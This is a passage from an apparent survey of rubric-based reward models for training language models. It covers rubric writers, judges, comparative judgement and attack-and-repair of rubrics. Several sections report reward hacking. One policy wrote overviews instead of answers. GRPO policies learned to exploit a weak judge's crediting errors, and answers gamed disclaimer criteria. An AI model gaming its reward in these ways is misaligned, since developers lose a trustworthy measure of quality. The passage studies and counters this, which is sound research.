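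Across four benchmarks, the Qwen3 version of C2 averaged 78.5%. An ordinary judge, trained on the same preferences but without rubrics, averaged 74.7%. Its average rose to 75.6% with rubrics from the untrained model and to 78.4%, about the same as C2, with rubrics from a model four times as large. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain C2's gain. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much text per verdict, but it still led by about two points on one benchmark when the ordinary judge got the same budget and took a majority vote.

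The results with Tulu were less impressive. C2 raised the average from 55.0% to 58.3%, whereas rubrics from the larger model raised it to 70.4%. The gap could mean that a weak model can't write good criteria even after training. It could also exist because the larger model had seen both answers, so its rubrics may have indicated which one it rated higher.

C2's main strength is limiting the damage from bad rubrics. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of the ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. Removing the judge's ability to assess rubrics also lowered Qwen3's score by 2.3 points, compared with 1.5 points for removing the trained rubric writer.

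### Training the writer and the judge together

C2 fixes its labels before training, using the untrained model's reactions. Rubric-ARM, from Xu and colleagues, instead trains the writer and judge in turns so that they adapt to each other. Both start from Qwen3-8B and first learn to imitate examples from OpenRubrics. The judge is then rewarded for choosing the better answer with the writer's rubrics, and the writer is rewarded when its rubric leads the judge to that answer. Each stays fixed while the other trains. The writer sees only the request, as in RubricBench.

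Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on a set of reward-model benchmarks, versus 70.1 for the separately trained OpenRubrics models. Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4, probably because an unreliable judge gives the writer a noisy reward. Half of the scores in these averages come from instruction-following tests, where the request states many of the criteria. A creative writing test is a better measure of unstated criteria, and there the improvement was smaller, from 60.3 to 63.2.

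Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, adapted this approach to score each answer separately, which makes it easier to use in GRPO. The judge scores each criterion as the probability it gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false", rather than as a yes or no. This breaks many ties between answers that meet the same criteria.

Preference data doesn't include scores for individual answers, so the judge's reward has to come from a comparison. The judge scores each answer n times, and each score for the better answer earns a reward if it is above the average score of the worse one. If the true difference between the answers is Δ and each score has random noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of a correct ranking is

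Φ(Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, this is 76% for a single score and 81% for an average of four, so averaging makes the reward more reliable.

The model that writes the rubric earns a reward when its rubric ranks the answers correctly, minus a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics. The full method averaged 73.1, compared with 69.3 before the reinforcement learning and 72.3 without the length penalty. Fewer criteria can be better. For a question about the difference between birding and bird watching, another method's rubric had criteria for being concise, organised and neutral, and an inaccurate answer won by meeting most of them. The new rubric mainly tested whether the answer explained the difference correctly.

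Both methods also produced somewhat better policies than RM-R1, an earlier judge trained to reason before giving a verdict. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO raised its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.2% to 42.7% with RM-R1, 44.8% with Rubric-ARM and 49.3% with Rubric-ARROW.

It is harder to tell whether the rubrics themselves improved. A jointly trained judge might learn to choose well almost regardless of the rubric, or the rubric writer might learn to produce criteria that help only that judge. One way to check is to give the rubrics to a different judge.

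### Attacking a rubric before using it

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison while testing their method for finding weaknesses in a rubric before any policy can exploit them. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a quality judge confirms the defect, a repair step changes the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. A reviewer then checks that the change hasn't damaged the other criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

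Suppose a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An attacker could pass it by writing that Paris is the capital of France and is in Asia. The repaired rubric would also check the stated location of Paris.

GPT-4.1-mini applied all the rubrics in the comparison, so the differences come from the rubrics, not the judge. The table gives per cent accuracy on four of the nine test sets and the average over all nine.

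| Rubric writer | Knowledge | Mathematics | Chat | Hard chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, prompted once | 62.0 | 70.6 | 64.4 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| The same model with attack and repair | 74.0 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenRubrics (8B) | 57.8 | 72.8 | 66.2 | 74.9 | 68.0 |
| Rubric-ARM (8B) | 58.3 | 70.0 | 68.1 | 78.3 | 68.5 |
| Rubric-ARROW (8B) | 53.1 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 79.1 | 63.9 |

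With a shared judge, Rubric-ARM's lead over OpenRubrics shrinks from 4.7 points to 0.5. The two comparisons use different test sets and scoring rules, but the drop suggests that much of the benefit of joint training comes from the judge or from how well the rubric writer and judge work together. In the chat columns, however, Rubric-ARM's small writer did better than the prompted Gemini model and almost as well as attack and repair. Training on preferences may therefore help a writer learn something about what people want from a conversation, even if it doesn't help much with mathematics.

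Attack and repair raised the average by 7 points, whereas revision barely helped in RubricBench, probably because each attack gives the model a concrete failure to fix. When Yang and colleagues removed the written answers, the average fell to 71.7. When they kept the answers but didn't aim them at the rubric's weaknesses, the average was 72.8.

The gains were about 12 to 13 points on knowledge and mathematics but only 4 on each chat set. The repair step requires every criterion to include the facts needed to check it, so a repaired rubric for a factual question can become a partial answer key. Adding those facts is useful, but it is a different task from identifying an unstated criterion, such as avoiding the term "distributed ledger" in an explanation for grandparents. The same Gemini model also served as the attacker, the quality judge and the reviewer, so if it doesn't identify jargon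 as a defect, more rounds won't add the missing criterion.

### Learning criteria from expert writing

Meta researchers have tried to supply the missing knowledge with examples of expert work. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), they removed sections such as the introduction from published computer-science papers and had models write replacements of similar length. Judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the replacement scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to reward broad coverage and penalise deliberate omissions.

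Meta's method treats the expert's version as the better one and revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics score it higher. An early test used sections from 13 papers, with five held out for validation. On those five papers, the original sections scored 4.2 points below the replacements at first and 2.76 points above them after seven rounds of revision. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B using the new rubrics and repeated the process to find weaknesses in the improved model.

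The human evidence consists of 38 judgements. In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times and the untrained one twice. For stories, readers preferred the trained model 19 times out of 20. These results are very unlikely to be chance, but they show only that training improved this model, not how it compares with the experts whose writing it was meant to approach. The model's score of 9.60 on paper sections, on a scale where human writing is set at 10, comes from Meta's own learned rubrics.

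The method also can't show why the expert's version is better. A rubric could favour the originals by describing good judgement about what to leave out, or habits that merely happen to distinguish human authors from models. The training may not transfer well to other kinds of writing either. Novaknown reports that it raised the model's score for Wikipedia articles only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without it. Meta partly blames the weaker Qwen judge that provided the rewards during training.

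## What does a list of criteria miss that a comparison of whole answers catches?

Experts write better rubrics than models do, but even an expert may not be able to list everything that makes an answer good. People can often tell which of two explanations of blockchain is better before they can say why. When they compare the whole answers, their judgment can reflect qualities that a rubric leaves out.

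### Knowledge that people can't put into words

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argued that people know things they cannot put into words. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, although any description they gave would fit millions of others. The British police had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but the picture served only as one clue among several. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of a disease, but students have to learn to recognise it at the bedside.

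Polanyi argues that we rely on the parts of a thing while attending to the whole, and can't fully attend to both at once. If you repeat the word "table" twenty times while concentrating on your lips and tongue, it stops meaning anything. A reader who checks an explanation one criterion at a time might similarly lose track of whether it works as a whole.

This doesn't rule out writing the list, because experts may later be able to state criteria that they can't state today. Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the actions in a skill, and that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it if we then put it back together. He thinks combining the parts is a more lasting difficulty, since nobody learns to swim by practising the separate movements. In a rubric, the formula that adds up the verdicts has to do the combining.

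### Teachers who overrule their own criteria

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) makes a similar case about university essays and other work with no single right answer. Teachers told Sadler that work they considered brilliant sometimes didn't excel on every criterion, and that work that did well on every criterion was sometimes mediocre overall. Many trusted their overall impression and adjusted the separate scores until the total matched it. With an automated reward, no one makes that adjustment, so any gap in the rubric affects training directly.

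While grading, the teachers sometimes noticed a specific quality that mattered a great deal but wasn't among the criteria they had given the students, and the rules didn't let them count it. Shankar and colleagues (2024) likewise found that people revise their criteria while grading. A rubric fixed before anyone reads the answers can't include what graders learn from reading them.

Sadler describes any list of criteria as a sample from a larger pool. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he assembled a collection of more than 50 from such lists, and it still wasn't complete. Under his strict test, a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or create outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or work that is strong on all of them and still not good. The attack-and-repair method in the previous section looks for the second kind of failure, but not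 for excellent answers that the rubric would mark down.

A Polish study of a legal examination found something close to the second kind. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that a judge with the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The judge may have misapplied the criteria, though, so the list wasn't necessarily at fault.

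Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, and he doesn't measure how often these problems occur. He also exempts work whose criteria cover everything that matters, such as a problem-solving method that only has to be correct, efficient and robust, so his argument applies much more to essays and eulogies than to sorting programs.

### The case for comparison

Comparing whole answers goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people distinguish two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. In the simplest version of his law of comparative judgement, each reading of an answer gives an impression equal to its true quality plus independent random noise. The probability that a reader prefers the better answer then follows the same formula as Rubric-ARROW's comparison of two single scores, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a curve of almost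 the same shape. Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry can both turn many comparisons into a scale of quality without written criteria.

Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, recommends comparing whole answers in examinations because this captures the kind of overall evaluation people expect a grade to reflect. *Adaptive comparative judgement* explains that the basic form of the method needs too many comparisons to be practical, so the software chooses pairs adaptively. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) describes a trial in which 23 teachers and examiners ranked 564 geography essays with a reliability of 0.97.

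Such a high figure suggests that repeating the process would produce much the same order, but that order could still be wrong. *Five go marking an exam question* describes a small pilot in Manchester's pharmacy programme, in which twelve judges compared 64 scripts that already had conventional marks. The judges were consistent, but their ranking agreed less well with the marks than hoped. The worst discrepancies seemed to come from inadequate judging criteria, so people who compare whole answers still need some shared idea of what to look for.

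### Lawyers using both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the two methods on the same 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a reply to a motion or a checklist for a share purchase. The tasks and their expert-written rubrics came from the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions of each answer at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompts set the level by asking for more or less of six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance.

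The 51 practising lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with the rubric or compared the three answers in pairs, but not both. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
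| Tasks where the pooled results put excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks where the pooled results put excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row makes comparison look almost perfect and rubrics almost useless, while the second shows a difference of only 13 points. Both are correct, but they are calculated differently. For the first row, Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgements on a task, ranked the three levels, and measured how well that ranking matched the intended one. The second row counts individual judgements, with tied rubric scores counted as half.

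Pooling comparisons reduces random error. Each pair of levels on each task had about 17 comparisons. If each comparison independently has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority of 17 favours it about 93% of the time. With a 54.2% chance, the majority favours it only about 64% of the time. Rank correlation then exaggerates this difference because, with three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

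The lawyers' errors seem to have been nearly independent. Two independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time would agree on 55.7% of pairs, and the lawyers agreed on 55.3%, although they generally saw different versions of the answers. The 0.908 is therefore a result for a panel, and one lawyer comparing two answers once would still prefer the lower-level answer about a third of the time.

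Absolute grades can benefit from pooling too. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. But pooling can't correct a rubric that favors worse answers, because more graders only give a more precise estimate of the score the rubric tends to produce. In *JudgmentBench*, about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. When two answers did differ on a criterion, the higher-level answer scored better only slightly more often than it scored worse.

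### How much of the advantage was length?

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would have matched the intended order more often than any of the lawyers did.

To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after replacing the lower-level answer with a new one that was longer than the excellent answer. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose that length adds L to the win rate when the excellent answer is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, while everything else adds Q:

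0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437.

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance. With length balanced, the win rate would be about 57%, not far above the 54.2% from the rubrics. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the rubric scores aren't corrected for length and cover a different set of judgements. L also isn't necessarily all bias, because a longer legal memo may deal with more of the issues.

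The results also give little support to the idea that comparison works by drawing on tacit knowledge, the expertise that lawyers can't articulate. If it did, it should help the most experienced lawyers most, but its advantage in win rate was 19 points for lawyers with four to seven years of experience and only 5 points for those with at least twenty. The second group had just seven people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits better with the simpler idea that comparing two answers is easier than scoring one.

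Like the lawyers, all eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them against a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons and 46.5% of rubric scorings. The better results from comparison may partly reflect a preference for longer answers, since always choosing the longer one would have got nearly every comparison right.

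### The reply on behalf of rubrics

Nagl, who also builds rubric judges, accepts that comparison is good at ranking answers but doubts that we can conclude much about rubrics in general from the study. The study's prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, so an overall impression was enough to find the better answer. Real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics exist to record those differences. No one had checked these rubrics against graded answers, either.

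Yang and colleagues partly answer the first objection. They generated answers with mixed profiles, strong on some qualities and weak on others, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. Comparison still did better, 58% to 45%, but no lawyers judged these answers. Their own data gives some support to the second objection. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. A rubric that mainly checks completeness could easily miss a difference in nuance.

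Nagl also cites a study of 205 student scripts from four American law-school exams. When GPT-5 graded the scripts with the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93. When it compared scripts in pairs with the same rubric, it did no better. This suggests that a good rubric can make comparison unnecessary, at least for predicting the grades of the professor who uses it. The study doesn't show whether those grades missed something that another expert would have noticed in a direct comparison.

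### A theorem about fixed lists

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that every fixed list has a blind spot. Let c₁, …, cₙ be any finite list of criteria, each of which gives a number to every pair of request and answer. Then there is some true reward R, which varies between answers, such that

min E[(R − a₁c₁ − … − aₙcₙ − b)²] = Var(R),

where the minimum is over all choices of the weights a₁, …, aₙ and the constant b. The left side is the average squared error of the best possible weighted sum. The right side is the error from ignoring the answer and always guessing the average reward. For this R, the whole list is therefore worthless.

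The proof treats each way of scoring answers as a direction in a space. A list of n criteria spans at most n dimensions. If there are enough different answers, the space has more than n dimensions, so some rewards are at right angles to all the criteria and have zero correlation with every weighted sum of them.

Suppose half of all readers are experts who want detail and half are beginners who want brevity, and half of the answers to each group are detailed. The reward R is +1 when the answer suits the reader and −1 when it doesn't. Knowing only whether an answer is detailed, or only whether the reader is an expert, doesn't help you predict R, and neither does a weighted sum of the two criteria.

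But the rule "detailed if and only if the reader is an expert" uses the same two criteria and predicts R perfectly. The theorem covers only weighted sums, so it doesn't rule out vetoes, dependencies or a judge who considers the whole list at once. Writing a rubric for each request also avoids this problem, since the rubric can require detail in one case and brevity in another. Gupta and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a model writes new criteria for each request.

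The theorem doesn't show that human standards are like R. Its proof starts with a list and constructs a reward that the list fails to capture, whereas people have their standards first and choose criteria that seem to track them. The same proof applies to any fixed set of features, including those that a trained reward model adds up in its last layer. Gupta and colleagues say they aren't refuting fixed criteria in complex real-world settings. Chen and colleagues go further than the theorem in their survey, reporting that fixed rubrics approximate complex reward functions poorly.

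### Ties among the best answers

A rubric of yes/no criteria gives full marks to both of two answers that meet every criterion, even if one is much better. As a policy improves, more of its answers get full marks, and GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all have the same score.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why errors among the best answers matter most. Ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original policy. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2, the top tenth of answers ends up with about 40% of the total probability, and the bottom tenth with less than half a per cent. Misjudging which of two terrible answers is better hardly matters, because the trained policy rarely writes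 either.

In their calculations, a reward that ranks the best 10% of answers correctly and misgrades the rest still brings the policy close to the best achievable win rate, once training has moved the policy moderately far from its starting point. The theory covers answers ranked in the wrong order, not ties, but a tie between top answers also gives the policy no reason to prefer the better one.

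Zhang and colleagues then measured how often rubrics written by GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers. Rubrics written from the request alone matched its choice 66.2% of the time on pairs from a weak model, but only 40.3% of the time on pairs from a stronger model. The 40.3% figure isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because a tie counted as a mistake.

Their remedy is to improve the list by comparing answers. A model identifies what distinguishes the two answers that score highest under the current rubric, then adds or refines a criterion. In one medical example, two very good answers tied until the rubric also required a statement that urgent imaging was necessary to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them included. After four rounds, agreement on the stronger pairs rose to 49.2%, or 47.9% when the answers came from a wider range of models.

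Policies trained on the refined rubrics also did better. On medical questions, the win rate against a stronger version of the model rose from 21.7% with the original rubrics to 31.4% after four rounds and 34.4% with the more varied answers. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured its preferences. But scores on HealthBench, whose criteria come from clinicians, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. Refining the rubric with one pair of mediocre answers raised the win rate to only 22.4%, while using one pair of very good answers raised it to 26.5%. The refined rubrics still scored GPT-4.1's choice higher in only about half of the stronger pairs.

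### What comparison costs

Comparing two answers is quick, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. At the lawyers' median speeds, comparing every pair is faster than scoring every answer with a rubric for up to five answers, and slower for six or more. Comparing every pair of the 564 geography essays would have taken 158,766 judgements. Choosing pairs adaptively avoids most of them, but a policy in training keeps producing new answers to rank.

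Comparisons are also open to biases unrelated to quality. Judges may favour whichever answer comes first, as some models did with the research proposals in *TASTE*, and checking both orders doubles the work. Length and layout matter too. Yang and colleagues could partly predict the choices in *JudgmentBench* from surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. Given one pair where the judge chose the first answer and another where the judge chose the second, their predictions would correctly identify which was which 67% of the time for the lawyers and 75% for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

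A bare preference also comes without reasons. Nagl points out that a student can't learn from it what was missing, and that a script's position in a ranking changes when the other scripts change. German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, which a ranking doesn't provide. Similarly, a developer can't tell from comparisons alone why a policy keeps winning. A rubric would at least show which criteria the policy met, whereas Yang and colleagues had to generate new answers and collect 300 more judgements to find out how much of the lawyers' preference was associated with length.

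## Does training against a rubric make the answers better?

Training against a rubric usually raises a policy's scores on other rubrics. It's less clear that the answers improve by other standards. In one medical experiment, judges with a rubric mostly preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without one mostly preferred the answers from before training.

### Medical and science questions

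Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B separately on medical and science questions, about 20,000 of each, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. They trained baseline policies on scores from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave without a rubric. The best rubric method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score, beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so 7% would raise a score of 35% to about 37.5%.

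A smaller experiment gives a better idea of where the medical gain came from. The policies were trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

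About two thirds of the improvement came from showing the judge a reference answer, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2 points. The human rubrics did no better than the model's, even though human rubrics had a large advantage in RubricBench. One likely reason is that the model here was given a reference answer, whereas the models in RubricBench were given only the request.

HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the test and the training answers. A policy that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would score well on both. GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because it has an answer key, but a later replication found little gain there. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and five judges. All five trained models improved on HealthBench, from 25.7% to between 29.6%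 and 33.9%. On GPQA-Diamond, averaged over ten orderings of the answer choices, the untrained model scored 37.0% and the trained models scored between 36.1% and 38.4%.

Search quality can also be tested without a rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to rewrite search queries. The reward combined a rubric based on experts' judgments with a score for finding passages that contain the answer. Recall in the top three results improved by up to 6% over policies trained with pass-or-fail rewards. But because the reward also scored the search results directly, the comparison can't show how much the rubric contributed.

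### Checklists for everyday requests

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tested a similar idea on requests from real users. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two answers to each of 130,000 requests. A larger model scored the answers on every checklist item, with help from a program on items that code could check. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, then used DPO to train Qwen towards the higher-scoring answers. They also trained versions on preferences from other sources, including the same judge without a checklist and Skywork, a leading reward model.

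The table gives results in per cent. The FollowBench column shows how often an answer met every constraint, and the last two columns are corrected for style or length.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
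| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

InFoBench and FollowBench score answers against lists of requirements, so they are close to being checklists themselves. IFEval uses programs to test explicit constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval have a judge compare whole answers. Training with the checklist gave better results than training with Skywork on the three tests of specific requirements but worse results on both whole-answer comparisons, so the paper's title is only partly right. The checklist barely changed the strict IFEval score but added 2.3 points under a looser version that tidies the answers before checking them.

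The comparison with the same judge without a checklist is better evidence of the value of checklists. The checklist did better on all five tests, by 3.7 to 8.0 points. Programs explain only some of this, since the checklist still scored 73.8% on FollowBench without them. The checklist helped most with constraints on content, such as a requirement that an answer about interest rates consider inflation. The starting model met all such constraints 60.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% after checklist training and 52.8% after training with Skywork. A judge that scores the whole answer may give too little weight to one added requirement.

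Early versions of the checklist policy sometimes earned reward by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. For the blockchain request, this might mean describing what a good explanation would cover. To prevent this, the researchers added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring a direct answer in a suitable tone, without unnecessary material.

### When the policy learns the judge's mistakes

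A policy trained with GRPO keeps writing new answers, so it has more chances to find ones that the judge overrates than the checklist policy, which learned from a fixed set. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical requests or 19,806 science requests, each with its own rubric. Either GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) or GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge) provided the reward. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but the policy never trained on the panel's verdicts. Any difference between the training judge's scores and the panel's therefore comes from the judges.

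Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited on 300 test requests. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums run over all the criteria. w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Otherwise, N and J are 0. Suppose the judge newly credits a blockchain explanation with being accurate (weight 1.0) and with using an everyday analogy (weight 0.7). If all three panel models find no analogy, the rate is 0.7/1.7 = 41%.

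With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. In medical runs with the weak judge, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A rising rate can exaggerate how much the policy is learning to exploit the judge. As real improvement slows, fewer new credits are deserved, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of them even if their number stays the same. The rewards are clearer evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising until about the end. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern to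 the panel's reward, rising from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then falling to 27.7%. The policy lost about a fifth of its gain but still finished well above where it started.

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%. These figures add up to 100%, so the 10.3% is a share of all verdicts, not just those on criteria the answers failed. In science, the judge wrongly credited 19.8% and wrongly rejected 4.4%. If the science answers failed 70% of the criteria, the judge credited about 28% of the failed criteria and rejected about 15% of the met ones. By the arithmetic for outcome checks, random errors at those rates should slow training without stopping it. The policy stalled, which suggests that the errors depended on how it wrote its answers.

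Across the four main runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had a language model sort them by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a criterion might require a blockchain explanation to say who keeps the records and why nobody can secretly change them, and the judge might give credit for only the first. In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related point, such as a general remark about online security, in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

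The grading prompt already included an instruction for the judges to mark a criterion as unmet unless the answer met every part of it, so repeating that instruction probably won't help much. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones seems more promising.

The strong judge's remaining 15% to 21% may not all be exploitation. On a separate set of answers, it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did, with macro-F1 scores of 80.2 and 80.1. The panel may therefore have rejected some credits by mistake, or on criteria where experts would also disagree.

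### Knowing when to stop

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in its prompt, have it write ten answers to each request, and measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(answer | request) − log P(answer | request and rubric)],

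with each log-probability averaged over the length of the answer. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it. In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was at least 0.91. With the weak judge, both peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of each other, so a developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop.

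The panel scored the untrained policy's answers at 0.75 when the policy was given the medical rubric and 0.25 when it was not. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria when they were stated, so its main weakness was predicting which criteria would apply.

### When the rubric leaves something out

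A better judge can't help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the policy's answers to 500 medical requests before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of requests when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

The models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The researchers repeated the ratings on HealthBench requests.

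| Quality | Medical test requests, before and after | HealthBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The answers to the medical test requests grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The proposed explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. When a language model classified 12,956 criteria, those that require something to be present, such as a list of at least three symptoms, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead or ramble.

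Training increased how often answers met the first kind of criterion, from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can meet the disclaimer criteria by ending every answer with advice to see a doctor.

The 90.2% is probably too high because it includes style criteria, which hold 11.3% of the weight, and the example given for that category, "jargon-free language", is a requirement to leave something out. Without the style criteria, the figure is still 78.9%, so the imbalance remains.

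The evidence that it caused the decline is correlational. Among a policy's answers to the same request, those that met more of the criteria for including things tended to be longer and to make more claims, including more incorrect ones. But the proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed, so the extra errors may simply come from saying more.

The instructions for the rubric-free judges also favoured shorter answers. The judges had to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it means the experiment compares a detailed rubric with a short list of general criteria. Nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred, and each configuration had only one training run.

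The results on HealthBench are more favourable. Under the strong judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 31.9% by step 350 and stayed close to that until the end of training. Clinicians wrote the criteria, so the policy evidently learned to include things that clinicians want. But HealthBench also puts 76.1% of its weight on including things. When the panel compared answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy on about 57% of the requests where it reached a majority in both comparisons. The trained policy's answers are clearly more complete, but whether they are better depends on how much a reader minds the added length and errors.

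Adding penalties to a rubric may not be enough to prevent this. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the trained policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as with them. They suggest that a model has trouble anticipating which mistakes a policy will make. Penalizing length directly is simpler. When Liu and colleagues did this in training with GPT-4o-mini, the average answer shrank from 3,869 characters to 1,815. The HealthBench score rose from 29.6% to 31.4%, although the test cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, which put longer ones at a disadvantage.

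### Adding a second judge

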